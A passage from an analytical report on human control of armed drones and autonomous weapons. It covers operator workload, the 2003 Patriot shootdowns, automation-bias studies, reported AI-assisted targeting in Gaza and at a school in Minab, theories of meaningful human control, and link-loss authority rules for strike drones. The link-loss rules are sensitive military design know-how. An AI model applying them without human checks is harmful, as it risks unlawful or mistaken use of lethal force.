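| Drones drift and the video breaks up | 20 s | 40 s | 1.5 |
| Links work and the autopilot is much better | 300 s | 20 s | 16 |

In the third row, the operator's capacity rounds down to one drone. If she started with four, three are now flying without proper attention.

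Even the first row is optimistic. Four drones at 20 seconds each fill the whole 80-second cycle, leaving her no spare time. The formula also assumes that the drones need her one at a time, but a jammer is likely to affect all four at once. The last drone in the queue then waits a minute, during which it flies 1.3 km at 80 km/h.

When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such waiting times in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by up to 67 percent in their simulation. Most of the delay came from operators who had lost track of the situation and didn't realise that a drone needed attention.

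One way around the limit is to command a group instead of its members. For example, the operator orders a swarm to surround a building, and the software assigns the positions. The US research agency DARPA tested this in its OFFSET programme, which ended with a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's commander there, who directed more than 100 aerial and ground robots. Body-worn sensors provided a running estimate of the commander's workload. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

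The answer to the question in their title is therefore a qualified yes, for an expert user on a training site. But a few minutes of overload matter more if an opponent can choose when they happen. Combat use has been much more modest. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used swarming software from the company Swarmer on more than 100 missions, typically with three drones. The crew was a planner, an operator and a navigator, which is still one person per drone. Without the software, the same mission would have taken nine people, so the saving is big for an army short of pilots.

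### The Patriot shootdowns

An operator with a large fan-out is mostly a supervisor, because the machines do the work and she steps in when something looks wrong. US Army Patriot crews already had this job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software can track and classify a target, then recommend or start an engagement.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet's friend-or-foe transponder wasn't working, and the battery had not yet received communications equipment that would have helped the crew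 compare their picture of the airspace with other units'.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew received an order to bring their launchers to a ready state, but no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In principle the crew were on the loop and could have stopped it, but they didn't realise in time that they needed to.

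In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, traced the shootdowns to choices made long before the war. Engineers had automated much of the engagement without working out what job was left for the crew. Hawley reports that a general described the work as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the army neither fully fixed this nor prepared crews for it. Crews trained largely on drills in which the right response was to follow the system, so they had little practice at noticing when it was wrong.

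These weaknesses were much more dangerous in Iraq because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board's 2005 study of Patriot counted about 41,000 coalition flights, while the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or roughly one for every 4,500 flights. At that ratio, even a very low rate of false alarms would put friendly crews at risk. The batteries seem to have intercepted all nine missiles, which probably saved many lives, but two of the eleven targets they destroyed were friendly aircraft.

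### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Hawley's crews showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In an early experiment, reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges, and to step in whenever the software missed a fault. The volunteers caught about 82 percent of the faults it missed when its reliability kept changing, but about 33 percent when its reliability was constant. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did far better, so the problem arose from trusting the software while busy with something else. A supervisor of several drones is in much the same position.

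Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a military scenario on 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could make officers worse supervisors, but that is only an inference, since the participants were civilians answering a survey.

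In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments with 558 participants. To raise the emotional stakes, they first showed participants pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians. Participants then saw a quick series of images marked as enemy or civilian, had to recall the label on one of them, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot or AI agent then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

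Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, as designers sometimes propose, and still deferred to the machine. They had reason to doubt themselves because the images had gone by fast and they couldn't look again. The result applies more to people who cannot check their answers than to trained analysts with a file in front of them.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, few of them military. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved deciding between options. Combining people and AI usually helped when people outperformed the AI and usually hurt when the AI outperformed people, presumably because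 people overruled it at the wrong moments.

This counts against the technical claim that divided authority is more dependable than software or a person alone. If the software is better at recognising radar vehicles, an operator who can overrule it may add errors. However, almost all of these experiments gave one person advice and left the whole decision to them. Only three assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance, as hybrid governance proposes. The experiments also had no opponent trying to fool the AI, so whichever partner was better at the start of a trial was still better at the end.

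These studies used AI that is now old, and more recent military trials raise the same problem more sharply. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which people and software planned responses to simulated battle problems. After the third, the Air Force announced that 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in September 2025 that the software in another American trial had produced more plans than the human staff in a fraction of the time, but that the plans weren't necessarily all viable.

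The 97 percent figure is for the best software, not typical software, and it comes from a press release by an organisation that wants to buy such tools. If the figure is accurate, a supervisor who is right half the time can add little on an ordinary day. She may be much more useful when an opponent feeds the software false data, but by then she will have got used to approving its plans after months of good ones.

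### Twenty errors in 200 nominations

Suppose targeting software nominates 200 targets and 20 of them are wrong. People review every nomination, approve all 180 correct ones and catch some of the errors:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong strikes | Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2.2% (4 of 184) |
| 50% | 10 | 5.3% (10 of 190) |
| 20% | 16 | 8.2% (16 of 196) |

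A person approved every strike in all three rows, so the reviewers who let through 4 wrong strikes and those who let through 16 both satisfy a rule that requires human approval. Approval this weak is nominal, because it makes the reviewer responsible but does little to protect the people at the target.

Reviewers can get worse at catching software's errors as the software improves. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images, as baggage screeners search for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. If an army cuts its software's errors from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, it should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of those that remain. Wrong strikes would still fall, but less than tenfold.

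Adding reviewers helps only if they can make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently catch half of 20 wrong strikes, an average of 2.5 remain (20 × 0.5³). If all three read the same file and find it equally convincing, the second and third catch nothing the first missed, and 10 remain.

The time spent on each nomination also matters. A reviewer needs about 33 hours to get through all 200 at ten minutes each, but 67 minutes at 20 seconds each.

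In an April 2024 investigation of Israeli targeting in Gaza by +972 Magazine and Local Call, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the person was a man, although the army knew that the software was wrong about 10 percent of the time. At 20 seconds each, an officer would approve 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch the few errors in which the software had marked a woman, but not those in which it had marked the wrong man.

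The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that its information systems are merely tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. No outside body has audited the reviews, so the public can't determine which account is right. The six officers gave detailed accounts that broadly agreed, but they were anonymous and may not have seen how other units worked.

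### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States bombed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026 and said the investigation was continuing. The account below therefore relies mainly on unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

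The accounts agree that the strike was based on an outdated database record. The site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Straight Arrow News reports in *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* that satellite images from 2016 showed a fence around the school and a separate entrance. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility seven years later.

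The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the site and remained highly confident throughout that it was military. They had some reason to be, because the Guards' navy did use other buildings on the same block, according to Just Security. Central Command had cut the team that assesses risks to civilians from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

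The software's role is less clear. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir that combines satellite imagery and other intelligence. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. This doesn't establish that Maven picked the school by itself. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

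Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly blames people, based on its own sources, whereas Bloomberg's sources include over-reliance on AI among the causes. These explanations can both be right. Bloomberg found that some military personnel expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, people skipped a check because they believed the software was doing it, which is both a human error and over-reliance on AI. Palantir later added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, so the company evidently saw a need for them.

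The accounts conflict more seriously over what the commanders knew. According to Straight Arrow News, three sources told CNN that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. That fits poorly with Bloomberg's account, in which reviewers had high confidence in the record. Both accounts could be right if the warning gave only a record's age and appeared on so many records that people stopped paying attention to it. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

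How to prevent a repeat depends on whether the reviewers had a warning. They needed better information if they had none, but if they had one and overrode it, more information would have changed little, and someone needed the power to stop the strike. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for others to review it afterwards (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

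### When supervision catches errors

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He reported the warning as a false alarm, though he later admitted that he hadn't been certain. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he had several reasons for doubt. An American first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar, which worked separately from the satellites, showed nothing. He was also an engineer who knew that the system was new and had faults.

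Petrov's independent evidence probably helped him more than extra time would have. The Kabul team had eight hours and spent them finding more support for its first idea. The Minab reviewers had several stages of approval but, as far as anyone has reported, only one underlying record. A reviewer needs a source other than the one behind the nomination, such as a recent satellite image, a public map or a colleague who hasn't heard the expected answer. Checking that source also takes time, so a commander who wants 1,000 targets reviewed in a few days needs enough reviewers or a shorter list.

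In a contested environment, the second source has to be one the opponent can't corrupt with the same attack. The drone's own map, for instance, can't reveal a spoofed position.

Training has to include cases where the machine is wrong, which Patriot crews rarely practised. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons among those of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. An army could similarly plant false target nominations among real ones, if it had a completely reliable way to remove them before anyone fired. It would then know whether its reviewers were catching 80 percent of errors or 20 percent, which most outsiders and probably many commanders can only guess at present.

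Someone must also be able to refuse without ruining their career. After Kabul, Said recommended that strike teams adopt procedures against confirmation bias, and one option is to assign a team member to argue that the target is wrong. That person needs the authority to delay a strike, since the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab was right but had no way to influence the decision. Refusal must also be technically possible. The Patriot crew in April 2003 could have rejected the phantom missile at almost any time before their launchers became ready, but not after the battery had fired.

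## What meaningful human control requires

A crew sat at the console when the Patriot battery fired on Lieutenant White's jet, and reviewers approved the strike on the school in Minab. Both attacks would satisfy a rule that requires only human involvement. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers use the term "meaningful human control" for a stricter standard, under which a person's influence over the use of force must be informed, timely and effective enough to support lawful decisions and to make it fair to hold that person responsible. Most of them accept roughly this standard, but they disagree about what it requires of a drone that has lost its communications link.

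### From a British policy dispute to a UN briefing

The term "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the campaign group Article 36. A minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had said that if a drone could find a target and ask a person for permission to attack, it would be "only a small technical step" to let it fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry considered this legal if the software could properly assess the rules of war.

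Article 36 asked the government to require meaningful human control over every individual attack. Under its proposal, the operator and the planners must have information about the target area, the reason a specific object was suggested as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. A person must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that setting a mission's parameters isn't enough by itself, because anyone launching a fully autonomous weapon would do that too.

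A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academic experts, proposed a stricter standard. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, the ability to react to changes since planning, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) replied in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that commanders have lacked this kind of awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a rock cannot be called back once thrown. If almost every weapon in history fails ICRAC's standard, the standard does little to identify problems specific to autonomy.

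Horowitz and Scharre studied how armed forces control weapons now and identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over it. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on lacks the first component, even though a human fires every shot. A pilot can have it even when launching a missile she can't call back, provided she knows how the missile behaves and where it works badly.

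They also identified a disagreement about the purpose of the term. One school sees meaningful human control as a design principle that helps people obey existing law. The other, which they call maximalist, wants a separate legal requirement, so that a weapon without such control would be unlawful even if it could comply with every other rule. Their own three components fit the first school better.

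In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) tried to give UN delegates a more detailed account. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability to a certain standard. Armed forces have to build this control in before a war, exercise it during attacks and enforce it afterwards. Roff and Moyes are more permissive than ICRAC on intervention, because they allow another system or process to intervene when events move too fast for a person.

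Roff and Moyes are stricter about what a person has to judge. They require human legal judgement on each attack, at the tactical level, because humanitarian law addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack. A general's order to clear a province doesn't meet this requirement, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

The law doesn't specify where one attack ends. An attack can include several targets, but nobody has settled how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. An army could call a day-long hunt across a district a single attack and claim to have judged it at launch. Roff and Moyes anticipated this and wanted the requirement for human control to keep the meaning of "attack" from expanding. *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR),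 warns of a related problem. Many people had stopped specifying control over "individual attacks" and might mean control over a weapon system or its critical functions. A navy can control a weapon system well, in the sense that it works and can be switched off, without anyone judging a particular attack.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their theory on the work of John Fischer and Mark Ravizza in the philosophy of free will. Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is truly their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone hurt in the street but can't leave the house fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through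 which a person acts, and adapt both conditions to it.

They call the first condition tracking. The whole system, people and machines together, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To make this precise, they borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked what would have happened if the facts had been different. Applied to a strike, the test has three parts:

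- If children were at the target, the system would register them.
- If no children were there, it would not report any.
- If their presence gave the commander a reason to hold fire, the system would hold fire.

A drone can therefore do what its commander wanted and still fail the tracking condition. If it destroys a radar vehicle on an empty road, it fails if it would have attacked just the same with a bus alongside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but which researchers found was detecting snow in the background.

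The reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers as well as the operator. Designers or lawmakers might, for example, build in a rule against attacking hospitals that no operator can switch off. The reasons can also be bad, so control in this sense makes a crime attributable but no less likely. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what she wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control and the commander culpable.

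The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to a person. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. For a weapon, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects.

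A system can fail this condition even if everyone means well. Suppose a drone's programmers know that it flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military, but they assume that commanders will decide where it is safe to use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have read only that the drone detects 95 percent of military vehicles. No single person both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it.

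More procedures may not be enough to ensure meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will weigh everything they should before deploying an autonomous weapon just because a procedure tells them to. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider, which includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and how well its operators are trained.

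### Requirements for designers

Engineers can't build "responds to moral reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four properties from tracking and tracing that designers can work towards. Their own examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties carry over to an armed drone fairly easily:

| Property | What it could mean for an armed drone |
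|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and stays within it | It may not attack in a hospital car park, however well its detector works there |
| People and software have appropriate, compatible representations | The operator and the detector mean the same thing by "radar vehicle" |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | A supervisor who can't stop the drone doesn't take the blame for failing to |
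| Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who know they are morally responsible | Each attack leads back to a named person who knew beforehand that she would answer for it |

The first property extends a car's operational design domain to cover where a system should work as well as where it can. The third is the most useful in a contested environment. If jamming stops the operator from intervening, she should bear less responsibility for what happens next, and whoever decided what the drone does without a link should usually bear more.

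*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), approaches the problem from military practice. It proposes three types of control to compensate for the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. Controls on the weapon can limit its types of target, range and running time. Controls on the environment can restrict the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out with barriers and warnings. The third type is human supervision, with the ability to intervene.

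The advantage of this scheme is that one kind of control can partly compensate for another. A commander who expects jamming can shorten the running time or choose an area with fewer people. But the scheme doesn't specify how much one control must be tightened to make up for losing another, so two commanders could restrict the operating area very differently in response to the same lost link.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

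Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that decides to bomb enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks who is responsible for this war crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could choose badly, and they can foresee less of its behavior as it learns and decides more for itself. The commanding officer ordered a mission but not this attack, and couldn't have predicted it. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for others to be fully responsible but understands too little to be responsible himself. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death.

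The usual reply is that commanders answer for what they deploy. Roff and Moyes think existing law can hold them responsible as long as courts treat the weapons as tools. A commander is responsible if she orders a crime, or if she fails to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under her effective control. Roff has also compared near-term autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies train to find mines, whose handlers can be guilty of neglecting their duty. Hepworth and colleagues go further and reject the idea of a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always precedes deployment.

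For the machines of 2026, the case for holding commanders responsible is the stronger one. The detector on a Molniya drone matches shapes that people chose for it. It makes no choice in Sparrow's sense, and a crew that launches the drone into a city can foresee that it will sometimes pick the wrong target. But a chain of human decisions doesn't guarantee that anyone in it is guilty of a crime. Serious criminal charges usually require knowledge or intent, and Roff and Moyes cite the view that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in hostilities. A law could formally close this gap by making commanders guilty regardless of what they knew or intended, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that this would be unfair to people who lacked control and hard to enforce in court.

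Ordinary weapons also cause some deaths without a culprit. If a well-tested shell falls short because of a hidden flaw, perhaps nobody is to blame, although the state may still owe compensation. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death. That answers Sparrow if failures are rare and the testing was honest, but not if an army avoided finding out how often its drone was wrong. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots therefore wants control to come first. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it told UN delegates in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of the weapon is a key part of that control.

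### The objection from dignity

Some people would object to letting a machine decide whom to kill even if it made no mistakes and a general accepted full responsibility for it. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls it profoundly disturbing that machines could make life-and-death decisions previously reserved for humans. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a machine reduces the person it targets to data and leaves them nobody to appeal to. Ruslan Anitin used gestures to beg a Ukrainian drone for his life, and he survived because people were watching.

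Amanda Sharkey reviewed these arguments in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She accepts that such weapons can violate dignity, but points out that other weapons do too and that "dignity" has several meanings. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Her comparison with other weapons is strong because artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and no gunner can hear them surrender. Defenders of the dignity objection can answer that somebody decided to shell that place at that moment, but the difference is one of degree, since somebody also decides to launch a drone.

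The dignity objection is most persuasive when the target profile describes people, and weaker when it describes a radar vehicle, although the vehicle may have a crew. People also have to decide how many additional deaths they would accept for the sake of dignity. If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, as Arkin thinks possible, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths, and many of the people the requirement was meant to respect might prefer the lower risk of being killed.

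People disagree about meaningful human control partly because they expect it to serve several purposes. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) want the person in control to catch malfunctions before they kill civilians, to be legally accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force. A commander who sets firm limits before launch may serve accountability well, but she can guard only against the malfunctions she anticipated. Whether she also ensures that a moral agent decides to use force depends on how specific her decision was.

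### Control by an organisation

Most of these conditions concern one operator or commander. Merel Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. In a NATO air operation, staff set objectives, study targets, estimate each weapon's effects and assign aircraft before any pilot takes off. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target. She has little control by a strict test, even though many people have examined that target for days.

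Ekelhof accurately describes control as shared among many people, rather than held only by the last person to press a button. But when many people share control, none of them may effectively exercise it. At Minab, reviewers at several stages relied on the same outdated record. The tracing condition is a useful supplement because it requires at least one person who both understands the operation and knows that they will answer for it.

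Other critics think the term is too vague to use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report complaints that it is ill-defined, ignores operational context and gives designers no concrete guidance. Horowitz and Scharre feared it would become an empty platitude. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree on human responsibility for lethal force but on nothing beyond that. The vagueness helped diplomats start talking, but it leaves engineers without a requirement they can test.

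Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They argue that control assumes close supervision over a reliable link, but that an opponent will attack the link and close supervision gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Armies already use mission command to manage subordinates they can't supervise. In a statement known as commander's intent, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the limits, and her subordinates work out the rest.

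The paper's example is an unarmed ground vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to notify her if a detour will add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour because the commander's aim was to save the soldier's life. She approves the decision once contact returns.

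That is probably the right outcome for an ambulance. For an armed drone, the equivalent would be attacking a vehicle just outside the permitted area because the commander wanted radars destroyed. If a drone relaxes its limits whenever it can't reach anyone, an enemy can also control when the limits apply by jamming its communications. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't extend to machines. A lieutenant can recognise that an order has become criminal and refuse it, which is a large part of why armies can give lieutenants discretion.

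They also place accountability with the military unit as a whole, which could bring back the gap they deny. An earlier version of the idea avoids some of these problems. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, modelled it on medical advance directives, in which patients state how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak. A commander would approve specific, bounded actions in advance, so a machine that lost its link would follow an instruction she had actually given.

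### Three missions

Three missions make the theories easier to compare. In the first, an operator with clear live video steers a drone into a radar vehicle. In the second, she chooses the vehicle, but the link fails two minutes before impact and the drone continues. In the third, a drone without a link searches a district for an hour and attacks whatever matches the profile of a radar vehicle. The verdicts below come from applying each theory's conditions to these missions, which its authors mostly did not discuss.

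| Conditions | Piloted strike | Chosen target, link lost | Area search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC (2014) | Met | Not met: she can't react or abort | Not met |
| Article 36 | Met | Probably met: she chose the target and started the attack | Not met if she only set the parameters |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Met | Met, as with a missile that nobody can recall | Met only if she knows enough to judge the attacks lawful |
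| Roff and Moyes | Met | Met while her information is still relevant | Not met if the drone moves on to a new attack without an order |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Met if she understands the drone and her responsibility | Tracing met; tracking fails if the drone would ignore a bus | Tracking fails in a town, but might hold in very simple surroundings |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Met, but takes up all her attention | Met if it fits the commander's intent | Met in principle, if the drone can follow the intent and its limits |

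All of them accept the piloted strike, but not merely because a pilot is present. An operator who can't interpret her screen, or who approves whatever the software outlines, fails the test in nearly every row. All of them also require somebody to understand the weapon and answer for its use.

In the second mission, they disagree about whether a person who has made a specific choice must also be able to reverse it. Past practice supports Horowitz and Scharre, since people have long used weapons, such as rifles, that they could not recall after firing. But a rifle bullet leaves almost no time for the facts to change, whereas two minutes is long enough for a bus to arrive and, in principle, for a drone to stop in response.

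In the third mission nobody chooses a specific vehicle, so the dispute is about whether approving a type of target in an area amounts to judging an attack. Article 36, Roff and Moyes mostly say no. Horowitz and Scharre say it depends on information, so the answer differs greatly between a fenced airfield and Zaporizhzhia. Under the SIPRI and ICRC scheme, the second and third missions both lack supervision, so control depends entirely on limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

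### Whether control can come before launch

The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders can exercise control entirely before launch if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, and use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and a founder of ICRAC, insists on a human decision close to the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require someone to be near the attack in space or time, but they doubt that current procedures give commanders enough understanding of the weapon.

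Tracing poses no obstacle in principle, since a person can be responsible for harm because of an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is. Tracking is harder to satisfy in advance. Either the drone must be able to detect any reason to hold fire that appears after launch, or the commander must pick a place where no such reason can arise. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment, and simple arithmetic shows how much each can matter.

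Suppose civilians approach a vehicle at random times, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives in the t minutes after the operator's last look is 1 − e^(−t/60). If the drone might attack any of ten such vehicles, the chance that someone has approached at least one of them is 1 − e^(−10t/60).

| Time since the last look | One chosen vehicle | Any of ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|
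| 20 seconds | 0.6% | 5% |
| 2 minutes | 3% | 28% |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The last column matters because the ICRC's legal test covers every strike that might follow. The commander's judgement at launch will usually still hold for one vehicle and two minutes, but it almost certainly won't hold for every strike in an hour's search. Discernment also helps, since a drone that reliably aborted for four out of five arrivals would cut the 15 percent in the third row to about 3 percent, though only against an opponent who hadn't learned to fool it.

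At sea, far from shipping lanes, almost nothing may enter the area after launch, so a commander could make nearly every decision beforehand. When the targets are people, limiting where and when the drone operates can't rule out a surrender, so control before launch would depend on the drone recognising one by itself.

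## Dividing authority between operator and machine before the link is lost

A commander who expects jamming has to decide beforehand what a drone may do without its link. Under hybrid governance, people set limits and choose targets while they have contact, the drone keeps checking whether the conditions for its permission still hold, and fixed rules determine what it does if those conditions fail. In a strict version, the drone gains no new permissions when it loses the link, so jamming can't turn it into a weapon that searches for its own targets.

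### From the commander's order to the attack

For the strike on the radar vehicle, the commander first sets the mission envelope. He might allow one attack on a radar vehicle inside a square 3 km across, during the next 20 minutes. The operator flies the drone there and designates a target by marking one vehicle on her screen. She could instead designate a target profile, and the software would choose the vehicle.

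From then on, the drone repeatedly checks whether its link works, whether it can determine its position, and whether the object in its camera still matches the one she marked. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls the decision based on such checks runtime admission. The system can allow an action, restrict it, deny it or refer it to a person. The drone has to keep checking because a condition that held at launch may fail later.

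The drone's authority widens only when a person in contact with it approves something, for example by marking a target. It narrows when a check gives a worse result, and it lapses when time runs out or the drone leaves the area. The ground station records each change. Nobody can pass on more authority than they hold, so if the commander has allowed one attack, the operator can't authorize a second.

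For a strike drone, the rules could look like this:

| State | What the drone may do | What narrows or ends its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Link good | Fly, point out possible targets, and attack the one the operator marks when she orders it | She cancels, or the drone reaches a limit of the envelope |
| Link degraded | Continue an attack she has ordered; accept a new target only if she marked it on a recent picture | The picture gets too old, or her commands stop arriving |
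| Link lost, target designated | Attack that one object and nothing else | Time runs out, the camera loses the object, the position becomes doubtful, or a possible civilian appears beside it |
| Link lost, no target designated | Leave the jammed area, try to reconnect, then return or land at a place chosen beforehand | It may not attack at all, and it disarms before landing |

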